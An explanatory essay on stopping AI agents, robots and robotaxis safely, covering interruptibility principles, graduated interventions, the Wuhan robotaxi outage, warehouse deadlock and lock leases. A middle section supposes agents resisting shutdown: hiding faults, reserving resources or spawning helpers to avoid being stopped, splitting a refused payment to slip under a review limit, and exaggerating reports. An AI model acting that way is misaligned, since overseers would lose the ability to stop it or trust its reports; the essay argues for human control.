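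The regulator's figures only partly support the idea that halts in the shares made the funds hard to price. InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* that 1,058 of the halts were in funds and similar products, not in ordinary shares. Late openings probably mattered more, since nearly half of the securities that the funds held did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange on time. But late openings don't explain everything, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff study, attribute the swings that set off the funds' halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell.

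The dependence is clearer for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a fund's shares at a set price. When an exchange halts a fund, trading in its options stops too. An exploratory study in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that options on halted funds went longer without firm prices even when the halts were not in force. The halts may not have caused this, because the halted funds were also the ones in most trouble.

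### The power to stop and the decision to use it

Many people who write rules for AI agents believe that an overseer should always be able to stop an agent, and should accept the loss of any unfinished work. The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agents lists interruptibility as one of ten principles. It means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls they use to do this. The controls should therefore operate outside the agent's own reasoning.

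Microsoft takes a similar position in a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

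One argument for this position is that the estimates in the formula are least reliable when they matter most. An agent that has gone wrong may hide it, so a reviewer may put the chance of harm at 2% when it is really 50%. Lost work can usually be redone, but some harms are permanent. Also, if having many dependents protected an agent from being stopped, an agent that wanted to keep running would have a reason to reserve more resources and start more helpers. An agent might also gain dependents by accident, and the agents that had spread furthest through a company would be the hardest to stop.

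The opposing argument is that stopping an agent has consequences of its own and is hazardous when badly timed. The ethics board in Philadelphia judged the alert this way, much as it would have judged a drug with side effects. In the purchasing example, stopping the agent is harmless before it reserves the budget but harmful an hour later. Harmful stops can also weaken oversight in the long run, because a reviewer whose last intervention halted a department's work will hesitate before the next one, even if it is urgent.

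Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the power to stop an agent from the decision to use it. The first argument is about the power, which should not depend on how many others are waiting. The second is about the decision, and the overseer can take the waiting parties into account without giving up any power. The overseer should judge whether a stop is worth it, and the agent should comply without making that judgment itself.

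Microsoft's rule against workarounds fits this division because it applies to the model. Suppose a gate refuses the heater payment and the purchasing agent splits it into ten smaller payments below the review limit. The agent might be right that the supplier needs the money and that people are waiting, but if agents may act on such judgments, a refusal no longer prevents anything, and the reviewer can't tell a helpful workaround from a harmful one. An agent that fails the task because of a refusal can still report what it holds and who is waiting, and ask for permission to release the budget. The reviewer should check that report against the budget system's records, because an agent trying to avoid a stop might exaggerate.

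Letting an agent finish its current step before it stops makes it less likely to leave half-finished work or held resources behind, but also gives it time to do more damage. A builder could provide one control that gives the agent a few seconds to stop in an orderly way before the platform cuts it off, and another that cuts it off immediately. The agent would have no influence over the length of the delay. In an emergency, someone would still have to choose between the controls without time to weigh the options, and perhaps with very little information.

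### Graduated intervention

Developers can make these choices easier by offering stops of several strengths. The Singapore Consensus recommends a range from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, along with a way to redirect an agent partway through a task without ending the whole workflow. Throttling limits how much an agent can do in a given time, and isolation cuts it off from particular systems. The table applies these interventions to the purchasing agent.

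| Intervention | In the purchasing example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The agent can make only a few small payments a day | It makes bad payments that are small enough to go through |
| Redirection | The reviewer tells the agent to cancel the order and release the budget | It misunderstands the instruction |
| Pause | The agent does nothing until the reviewer decides | A message that it has already sent reaches the supplier |
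| Isolation | The platform cuts the agent's access to payments and to the supplier | It acts through some access that nobody thought to cut |
| Shutdown | The platform ends the agent's run | Helpers that it started carry on working |

An intervention that restricts the agent only mildly may still do serious harm to its dependents. A throttled agent takes longer to finish, so it may hold the budget for days, whereas a veto would have led it to release the budget within minutes. Isolation can harm dependents more than expected if it cuts the agent off from the budget system as well as the payment system, because the agent then can't release its reservation. A builder should therefore assess the harm to dependents separately for each intervention and not assume that it rises steadily from throttling to shutdown.

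The Consensus leaves deployers, the organisations that use agents, to set the thresholds for intervening. These should suit their circumstances and tolerance for risk, and be proportionate to the severity of the anomaly. In the formula, severity mostly corresponds to *pL*. The principle does not mention the parties waiting for the agent, so a deployer who followed it exactly could choose the same intervention for an agent with five dependents as for an agent with none. Adding the number of dependents to the information the reviewer sees would be a simple improvement.

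The US stock market has used a graduated stop since 2013, and the halts of August 2015 were its last stage. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe how it works:

1. The system sets a band around a security's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it.
2. If offers to buy or sell reach the edge of the band in a way that could push trading outside it, the market has 15 seconds to correct itself.
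3. If it does not, the exchange halts trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

In most cases, prices returned to the band within the 15 seconds, so no halt was needed. Moise and Flaherty compared the system with the simpler circuit breaker it replaced, which lacked the gentler first stage. Halts became less frequent for large, heavily traded securities but more frequent for the rest. Cancelled trades, their measure of trades made at clearly mistaken prices, did not fall overall. The two systems ran in different years, so market conditions may explain some of the difference.

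Setting the thresholds has also proved difficult. In 2023 the exchanges proposed narrower bands for most of the funds that still had wide ones, arguing that this would protect investors and avoid unnecessary halts. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) rejected the proposal because the exchanges had not shown that it met the legal standard, which includes protecting investors and keeping markets orderly. A company that has run its agents for a few months will have much less data than the exchanges, which had a decade of detailed trading records, and should expect to revise its thresholds often.

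Whether a mild intervention is enough also depends on what can be reversed. If the company can recall a payment within a day, the reviewer can let the agent carry on under a limit and correct any mistakes later. If the payment is final, the reviewer has a stronger reason to hold it. Under the Consensus, the duty to reverse an agent's effects may fall on the deployer, the platform provider or both. The two need to agree in advance who will do it, because each may otherwise assume the other will. They also need to decide what happens if a reviewer never answers.

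Graduated stops work best when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice that a mild intervention has failed and try a stronger one. They are less useful against harm that is sudden and permanent, or against an agent that behaves well while throttled and waits for the limit to be lifted. In those cases the overseer may have to go straight to a full stop and accept the harm this does to everyone waiting on the agent.

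## Stopping robots and vehicles that share space

When a software agent stops with a budget reserved, someone with the right permissions can release the budget remotely. A robot or car that stops also blocks the floor or road beneath it until it moves, and it can't move without power. Builders therefore have to decide where a machine should stop and whether it can still move afterwards, as well as how fast it should stop.

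### Three ways to stop a machine

The European standard EN 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them by what happens to the power driving the moving parts, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what they mean for a robot arm.

| Category | Power to the moving parts | How a robot arm stops | What it takes to move again |
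|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Someone has to restore the power |
| 1 | Kept until the machine stands still, then cut | The arm slows down along its programmed path | Someone has to restore the power |
| 2 | Kept throughout | The arm slows down under control | A new command is enough |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts. Universal Robots uses it when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault, since a faulty controller may be unable to stop the arm. However, the arm may leave its path and hit something it would have missed in a controlled stop.

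An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to a product manual from the motor maker JVL. It must also override every other function in every mode. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* states that cutting the power must not cause further hazards and that resetting the stop must not restart the machine. Otherwise, the machine could start moving while somebody was still next to it.

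These rules protect the people nearby but can inconvenience everyone who needs the space. After an emergency stop, a mobile robot has no power and remains an obstacle until a person resets and restarts it. A category 2 stop leaves the robot able to drive into a side bay, so it suits an ordinary pause, such as when a reviewer needs time to check an order. It is a poor choice if the controller may be at fault. A builder could offer both stops, like the orderly and immediate controls for software agents, and let the robot clear a junction before the orderly stop takes effect.

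Some machines can't safely stop where they are. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman writes that any useful machine run by AI will sometimes get stuck and need a "safe holding pattern" until a person can help. Koopman's examples are pausing, pulling over to the side of the road, circling in mid-air and cutting power to the moving parts. The right choice depends on both the machine and its surroundings. Cutting power to a robot arm behind a fence can be safe, but cutting power to a car on a motorway endangers other people.

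### What counts as a safe stop on the road

The equivalent for automated vehicles is the minimal risk condition, a stopped state that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must take over when the system signals them to. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so a level 4 taxi can operate without a driver.

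In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the concept of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet. Without one, a car on the hard shoulder and a car standing in the middle lane could both qualify. Smith had been making this case for four years when Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during a blackout in San Francisco. Smith accepts that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote assistance from human staff. But if it would simply pause in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", Smith says it arguably belongs at level 3. Such a car depends on a person to get it out of trouble, much as a level 3 car depends on its driver.

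Sometimes stopping in the lane is the least dangerous choice. A car that has lost its sensors shouldn't try to cross two lanes of traffic to reach the shoulder. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, because a person whose engine dies also stops in the lane, but it doesn't excuse a car that could have driven on to the next exit. Smith regrets that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition". The new name might describe the weak definition more accurately without strengthening it.

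A minimum standard for individual cars would not address how many stop at once. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each stops in a traffic lane once per 1,000 hours of driving, for ten minutes. If the stops are unrelated, the average number of cars blocking a lane at any moment is 500 × 1/1,000 × 1/6, or about 0.08, and a single recovery crew could probably cope. If all the cars depend on one data link and stop when it fails, the crew may face 500 at once. The average would hardly reveal this danger, because one such failure a year adds only one stop to the nearly nine that each car would make anyway in a year of continuous driving.

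### The Wuhan failure

A mass stop of this kind happened on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

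Some of the cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers could open the doors but had nowhere safe to go. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on a raised section of the city's Third Ring Road. Lu could not reach customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car pulled off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

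Other passengers had different experiences. One saw a message promising staff within five minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese news report. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee also blamed the network and offered a refund, and the passenger got out and walked away. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system disconnected the call each time, and customer service answered only after more than twenty calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). These few accounts don't show how long passengers typically waited.

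The cause remains uncertain. Police preliminarily blamed a "system failure", which leaves most explanations open. Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but by late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not explained the fault or how it had fixed it.

The leading theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and each stopped where it was, as designed. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states this as fact but gives no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang interviewed, thought it more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars had stopped at the same time. Lu's experience also fits the theory, since the car could evidently still drive once the emergency system had responded.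 But a faulty software update or a mistaken command from the servers could also have stopped a hundred cars at once. The messages about the network came from Apollo Go's own staff and equipment, so they are some evidence of a network problem, but they don't show what caused it.

If the theory is right, each car may have worked as designed, and the design was at fault. Industry analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected a "safe stop" mechanism that did not adequately account for how a mass failure would affect traffic. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. To do that without a connection, a car would have to keep track of the next place it could stop without blocking anyone, and be able to drive there using only its onboard systems. On an elevated road, that might mean driving to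 the next exit.

Chinese regulators responded to the failure well beyond Wuhan. In April three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The authorities also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, which said their existing services were running normally. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that the review ended in late June and that some cities then gradually began to issue permits again.

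A draft national standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected cause. According to 数智研究社, it requires an automated car to carry out a reasonable response with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, so the operator can't leave such problems to remote staff. This resembles the minimum requirement that Smith proposes, but its effect depends on what counts as a reasonable response. If stopping in a live lane is enough, the standard would permit a repeat of the Wuhan incident.

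Apollo Go's customers in Wuhan also went without the service for about four months. Residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and in August passengers could order rides in three districts away from the busy centre. FintecDaily reports that in one of them, Caidian, the app accepted orders but some users waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August the service updated its terms so that anyone who orders a ride accepts the risk of network failures, lost communication and power cuts, though drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi have not agreed to those terms.

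### Driverless cars in the way of emergency crews

A single stopped car can do serious harm in the wrong place. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Another drove into a crime scene in Los Angeles in December 2025 and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's head of emergency management, told a hearing in March that police and firefighters were having to move stalled robotaxis themselves. Smith calls such work a subsidy from emergency services to the companies.

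On 8 July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and to keep enforcing the law against those that don't deal with significant safety problems.

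The letter gives no count of incidents and names no company, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It also sets no technical requirement. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has started to draft its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, and that guidance could include such a requirement.

The regulator complains about cars that drive into emergency scenes when they should have stopped sooner, and about cars that block ambulances because they stopped in the wrong place or failed to get out of the way. Programming a car to stop whenever it is unsure would reduce the first problem but make the second worse. The car needs to stop before it reaches the scene and still be able to move, perhaps backwards, when someone tells it to. In the machinery standard's terms, it needs something like a category 2 stop and a way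 for an officer at the scene to give it a simple instruction.

Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, and points out that particular cars may have to be freed before the rest. This is hard for a company that handles each car as a separate case. A wait-for graph of the stopped cars would show the recovery crew what order to move them in, starting with a car that has a clear road ahead and continuing with those behind it. If the cars were blocking each other in a circle, the crew would have to tow or reverse one of them first.

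### How one halted robot delays a warehouse

Warehouse operators have better information than cities do, because one computer often plans the paths of all the robots. It gives each robot a route and a timetable so that no two robots are in the same place at once. Robots fall behind when their wheels slip or a person steps in front of them. A common solution is to keep the order from the timetable and ignore the exact times. The software records the robots' order at each crossing, and a robot may enter only after those ahead of it have left.

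These rules form a graph, which engineers often call an action dependency graph, with an arrow for each case where one robot must wait for another to finish a move. If the arrows never form a loop and every robot keeps moving, however slowly, they will all arrive without colliding. But pausing a robot breaks the second condition, and the delay spreads from robot to robot.

Suppose robot A passes through crossing X before robot B. B then passes through crossing Y before robot C. A and C never use the same crossing. In the plan, A leaves X after 10 seconds, B leaves X after 20 and Y after 30, and C leaves Y after 40.

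Now someone pauses A for 300 seconds just before it would have left X. A leaves at 310 seconds, B leaves X at 320 and Y at 330, and C leaves Y at 340. Each robot loses 300 seconds, even though C spends most of that time at an empty crossing, waiting for a robot that is stuck elsewhere. Spare time in the plan would absorb some of the delay. If C had been due to leave Y at 100 seconds instead of 40, it would have lost only 240.

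The software can limit the spread by changing the order or planning a new route. The table shows the seconds lost under each response.

| Response | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the planned order | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Let C pass Y before B | 300 | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| Let B pass X before A | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Send B round X on a route that takes 60 seconds longer, and let C pass Y before B | 300 | 60 | 0 | 360 |

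Letting B go before A is best, but it works only if A has stopped short of the crossing and left B room to pass. If A is standing on X, B needs the detour, and a crowded warehouse may not have one. The best total delay is then 600 seconds. Stopping A a short distance earlier would halve it. Once A has left X, pausing it no longer holds up B or C at these crossings.

B should take the detour only if the pause would otherwise make it wait more than 60 seconds, but the software can't predict how long a person will take to decide. A builder could let the person enter an estimate in the pause control. The control could also follow the arrows backwards and show the person which robots the pause would delay.

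Changing the order carelessly can turn a delay into a deadlock. Suppose B and C must go through the same one-lane aisle in opposite directions, and the plan puts B first throughout. If the software puts C first at C's end of the aisle but leaves B first everywhere else, both robots may enter and meet in the middle. The software has to put C first along the whole aisle or leave the order alone. Before making any change, it should redraw the graph and reject the change if the new arrows would form a circle.

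### Why robots can freeze face to face

Many robots also have a collision-avoidance filter as a backup for when the plan fails or there is no central plan. It changes the speed and direction requested by the robot's planner only as much as needed to keep the robot a safe distance from others. In effect, it is a gate that can adjust an action as well as refuse it. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast a robot can approach an obstacle when the gap is small.

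Such a filter can leave two robots stuck even when both follow it exactly. Suppose each robot may approach the other at a speed of at most *kg*/2, where *g* is the distance between them beyond the required minimum and *k* is a constant the designer chooses. Both robots are set to drive straight ahead at 1 metre per second, the minimum distance is 1 metre, and *k* is 1 per second.

Until the robots are 3 metres apart, the filter changes nothing. At that point *g* is 2 metres, and the limit equals the speed they are already driving at. From then on each robot approaches at *g*/2, so the gap shrinks at a rate of *g*, which gives

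*g* = 2*e*^(−*t*)

where *t* is the time in seconds. The gap is about 74 centimetres after one second and just over 1 centimetre after five, when each robot is moving at less than a centimetre per second. The robots never collide, but they also never pass each other. The filter has met its safety requirement while the work has come to a halt.

The filter makes the smallest change to each planner's command that satisfies the limit, so it slows the robots down instead of steering them around each other or backing them away. Each planner's command is to go straight ahead, and slowing down changes that less than slowing down and turning would. Backing away would be an even larger change.

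This freeze depends on symmetry. Müller opens the thesis on deadlock among mobile robots with a thought experiment by the medieval philosopher al-Ghazālī, in which a thirsty man faces two equally good glasses of water. He can't take either unless one seems prettier, lighter or nearer to his right hand. A small difference can also be enough to free the robots. If one is slightly to the side of the other's path, the filter removes only the part of each robot's motion that would bring them closer together, which leaves a small sideways motion. With the numbers above and destinations far ahead, a sideways offset of 1 centimetre grows about sevenfold each second at first, and the robots are side by side in under three seconds.

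Real robots are rarely lined up perfectly, so in open space this kind of freeze often ends by itself. It is more stubborn between shelves, where there is no room to move sideways, or when several robots hem each other in. Designers have three usual remedies:

- A small perturbation gives each robot a random sideways nudge when it has made no progress for a while. This is simple, but it needs free space, and two robots may nudge the same way several times before they get past.
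- A turning rule tells every robot to pass on the same side, for example by keeping right. The robots don't have to communicate, but they still need room to turn.
- A priority rule makes the robot with the lower rank give way, by reversing if necessary. This can work in a one-lane aisle, provided that the robots know each other's rank and the lower-ranked one has free space behind it.

Pausing a robot can make the priority rule fail. If the lower-ranked robot is paused, it can't give way, and the other robot will wait until someone resumes it. The simplest fix is for the control software to mark every paused robot as a fixed obstacle, so that the robots that can still move have to give way. If the paused robot fills the aisle, the other one has to back out and take another route, which the filter alone will never make it do.

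### Teaching robots to get out of a deadlock

Robots can also learn what to do when they block each other, so developers don't have to write such rules by hand. Müller tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives rewards for good results. One robot's best move depends on what the others do, so Müller trained several robots together and compared ways of sharing information between them.

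Müller's tests used seven adjustable grid layouts. Four were small scenes in which Müller varied the starting points, the destinations and a feature such as the length of a corridor or the position of a passage. Two were warehouses, one with aisles in a fishbone pattern and the other with or without dead ends. The seventh was a factory floor, with or without separate aisles leading to the destinations. In the larger layouts, Müller compared learned behaviour with conventional path-finding methods by how often the robots reached their destinations and how many steps they took. Müller also varied the number of robots, put trained robots into different layouts, and used a separate simulation program to model a more realistic factory without a grid.

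Learned behaviour did better than fixed rules in complex, crowded layouts. It worked best when training could use information from all the robots but each robot later acted on its own observations. Fixed rules remained competitive in simpler layouts, or where the robots had plenty of room, because they needed less computing. Müller cautions that the learned approach needs careful tailoring to each site.

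A builder should therefore probably start with fixed rules and try learning only where crowding still causes frequent stalls. A check for circles rules out deadlock if the graph includes all the waits and the robots obey the check, which is a stronger assurance than a high success rate in simulation. Robots trained only with moving partners may also respond badly to one that has stopped for good. If people will pause robots in the real warehouse, the training should include robots that stop without warning, in awkward places and for unpredictable lengths of time.

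Müller argues that planners often neglect deadlock when they design a warehouse. Deadlock is easiest to deal with at that stage, when passing places and side bays can be added to a drawing rather than to a finished building. A robot can wait in a side bay while a reviewer makes a decision, and a passing place lets other robots get round one that stopped before it could reach a bay.

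## Releasing what a stopped agent holds

A software agent that stops when it holds nothing blocks no one, much like a robot waiting in a side bay. If it stops while holding a lock, the builder has two bad options. Keeping the lock leaves anything that needs it waiting, and releasing the lock may expose data that the agent has only half changed. The programming language Java once had a command for each option, but its developers withdrew both.

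### Why Java withdrew its stop commands

A Java program can run several threads, which are strands of work that run side by side and share data. Early versions of Java let one thread suspend or kill another at any moment. Java's developers began advising against both commands in 1998, and the official document *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* explains why.

A suspended thread kept its locks, so no other thread could use the resources they protected until the suspended thread resumed. If the thread meant to resume it needed one of those locks first, neither could ever continue. The deadlock in the purchasing example arises in the same way.

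Killing a thread released all its locks at once. If the thread was halfway through a change, other threads could read inconsistent data, and errors could appear without warning hours or days later. Suppose an agent is moving $20,000 from a project's "available" column to its "committed" column, and someone kills it after the subtraction but before the addition. If the platform then releases the lock, the next agent finds the $20,000 in neither column and may refuse an order the project can afford.

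A thread being killed could in theory repair the data before it stopped, but this was hard because the kill could arrive almost anywhere in the program, and a second one could arrive during the repair. An AI agent told to clean up when someone shuts it down would face the same problem.

Shutting down an agent can cause either of the problems seen in Java. Locks the agent holds in an outside service may outlast it and block other processes. If a builder fixes this by releasing every lock at shutdown, other processes can then use data the agent had only partly updated.

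Java kept the kill command for a long time despite the warnings. It stopped working in version 20 and was removed in version 26, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*. Programmers had evidently learned to manage without the suspend command. OpenJDK's *Remove Thread/ThreadGroup suspend/resume* reports that when the developers proposed removing it, they searched about 176 million classes (units of Java code) and found only 87 uses.

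### Stopping only at safe points

Java's replacement for both commands is a flag that the controlling thread sets to request a stop. The target checks the flag regularly and stops when its data are in order. This suits language-model agents, which work in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the platform carries it out and returns the result to the model. The platform can check the flag between actions, so the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

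However, some gaps between actions are not safe places to stop an agent. The purchasing agent, for example, is between actions just after it reserves the budget, when it still holds that money. The builder has to mark as safe the gaps where the agent holds nothing that others need and has left no record half changed.

An orderly stop has to wait for the next safe point. Suppose an agent's work has three stretches between safe points, lasting 1, 1 and 10 minutes. A stop request made at a random moment will probably come during the long stretch, and the average wait is 4.25 minutes. Adding a safe point in the middle of the long stretch cuts the average to about 2.2 minutes, while adding one to each short stretch makes almost no difference.

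Some threads never respond to a request to stop, for example because they are stuck waiting for input. The Java explanation offers no general remedy for this, so the builder needs both an immediate and an orderly way to stop an agent.

A shutdown can also arrive while the agent is paused. In Java, the stop routine has to wake a waiting thread, because the thread doesn't check its stop flag while it waits. Waking an agent that the reviewer no longer trusts is risky, so the platform should keep its own list of the agent's locks and be able to release them itself.

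### Letting go before asking a person

The best place for a safe point is just before the agent asks for approval. The agent chooses an action, notes the version of each record it relied on, releases its locks and then asks. Once approved, it takes the locks again, checks that the records haven't changed, and acts. This way it holds the locks for only seconds, even if the review takes hours.

The drawback is that things can change during the wait. If another agent spends part of the budget, the reviewer may approve a purchase that the project can no longer afford. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a set of rules for coding agents, handles this by letting a step go ahead only if the authorisation, the review and the test results all refer to the current version of the work. If such a rule covered every record an agent had read, even trivial edits would send the agent back to the reviewer. A builder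 could instead tie the approval to the few facts it depends on, such as the price, the supplier and a sufficient balance.

An agent can't always release what it holds. If it releases its claim on a supplier's last 200 heaters, another customer may buy them. It may also be paused unexpectedly, before it can release anything. These cases need a lock that expires on its own.

### Leases and numbered tokens

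A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it, so a crashed or paused agent can't keep a resource forever. But a paused agent may resume after its lease expires and act as if it still held the lock. Kleppmann (2016) describes this problem in locks shared between computers and explains how to fix it with a numbered token.

Suppose the company replaces its budget reservation with a 60-second lease on the budget record. The table shows what can happen if the record's store doesn't check tokens.

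| Second | Event | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The purchasing agent gets the lease and token 33 | $50,000 |
| 10 | It reads the balance and plans to deduct $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | A reviewer pauses it | $50,000 |
| 60 | The lease expires, and the shipping agent gets a new one with token 34 | $50,000 |
| 90 | The shipping agent deducts a $3,000 deposit | $47,000 |
| 620 | The purchasing agent resumes and writes the balance it worked out earlier | $30,000 |

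The account balance should be $27,000, but the deposit is missing from the record and neither agent has received an error message. Programmers call this a lost update, and it can happen even when neither agent is paused. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

With a token check, every write includes its holder's token number, and the store saves the highest number it has received. It records 34 at second 90. At second 620 it rejects the write with token 33 because 33 is lower than 34, so the balance stays at $47,000. The purchasing agent can then request a new lease with token 35, read the current balance and write $27,000.

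Kleppmann explains that checking the lease just before writing is not enough, because a pause can fall between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write until after the lease has expired, as in an incident at GitHub where packets arrived about 90 seconds late. A pause between the check and the write is normal for an agent behind an approval gate, because the gate holds the write after the agent has decided to make it.

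The token check can still let through a write with an old token. If the shipping agent had read the balance but not yet written anything by second 620, the store would not have received token 34 and would accept the write with token 33. The shipping agent would then overwrite that write's result with $47,000, and the record would no longer include the heaters. To prevent this, every holder should present its token when it first reads, so that the store records the new number before the holder relies on the data.

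The check also has to happen where the change takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires the system to reject a worker whose ownership has passed to another, even if it is still running. The lease in *Loop Engineering* is weaker because it relies on agents to cooperate through shared records, so two agents can still collide between reading a record and writing to it. *Claim Plane* (2026), a design for coding agents that share one working copy of a codebase, combines a lease with an operating-system lock and a token whose value rises. In one mode, a trusted go-between performs the file operations and rechecks the lease at every request.

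Outside suppliers and payment services don't usually check a company's tokens, so requests to them should pass through a go-between that checks the tokens first. The go-between can't recall a request that has already gone out. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns against treating a new token number as evidence that the previous holder's action never happened.

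Not every lock needs this protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that keep data correct from locks that only save effort. If the worst outcome is that two agents research the same supplier, a simple lease is enough.

### How long a lease should last

A short lease can expire while a healthy agent is still working. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a system for sharing documents among agents in which a write lease lasts 30 seconds by default. When the language model took more than 20 seconds to respond, the lease sometimes expired before the model finished, and the system threw away valid work. Parakhin still sets the length by rule of thumb, because a formula would require knowing how response times vary.

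A lease long enough to cover any approval can keep a resource locked long after the agent holding it has crashed. If the lease lasts four hours and the agent crashes in the first minute, dependents wait almost four hours. Short leases with regular renewal avoid this. An agent that renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds can hold the resource all day, but if it crashes, the lease expires within a minute and frees the resource.

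If an agent renews its own lease, pausing the agent stops the renewals and it soon loses the lease. If the platform renews the lease on the agent's behalf, the resource stays locked until the pause ends, so the builder has to decide how long the platform should keep renewing.

Suppose losing the lease would force the agent to redo $30 worth of work, and dependents lose $2 for every minute the resource stays locked. A simple rule is to keep renewing the lease for 15 minutes, when the waiting has cost as much as redoing the work would. If the approval arrives within that time, holding on was the cheaper choice. If it takes longer, the company pays $60, half for the waiting and half for the repeated work, whereas releasing at once would have cost $30. The total is therefore never more than twice the lowest possible cost.

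A company with records of past approvals can do better. Suppose two thirds take four minutes and the rest take two hours.

| The platform keeps renewing for | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No time at all | $30.00 |
| 5 minutes | $18.67 |
| 15 minutes | $25.33 |
| As long as the reviewer takes | $85.33 |

Five minutes covers the quick approvals without much waiting for the slow ones. If the dependents lost $20 a minute instead of $2, releasing the resource immediately would be cheapest.

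A builder might prefer to release a resource only when its holder has really failed. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined leases with health checks in a gate that stops one agent from destroying another's work to get a file, lock or other shared resource. They tested two small language models on 60 conflicts. The models displaced a healthy task in 73.3% of cases when they had only an instruction to preserve existing work, and in none with the gate. The share of cases in which the old task survived and the new one succeeded rose from 21.7% to 91.7%, mostly because the gate offered safe alternatives, such as a different file. A lock that made agents take turns left the displacement rate at 87.5%, the same as with no protection, because it controlled when an agent could act but not whether it had the right to displace another. These rates may not apply to larger models,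 which might follow the instruction better.

The gate's protection ended when the lease expired, so if a healthy task missed its renewal, another task could destroy it. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend reliable renewal or a health check before another task takes over the resource. A paused agent complicates this check because it is alive but makes no progress. If the check counts it as healthy, the agent keeps its resources for the whole pause, so the limit on renewals should apply regardless of the result.

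### Warning the next holder

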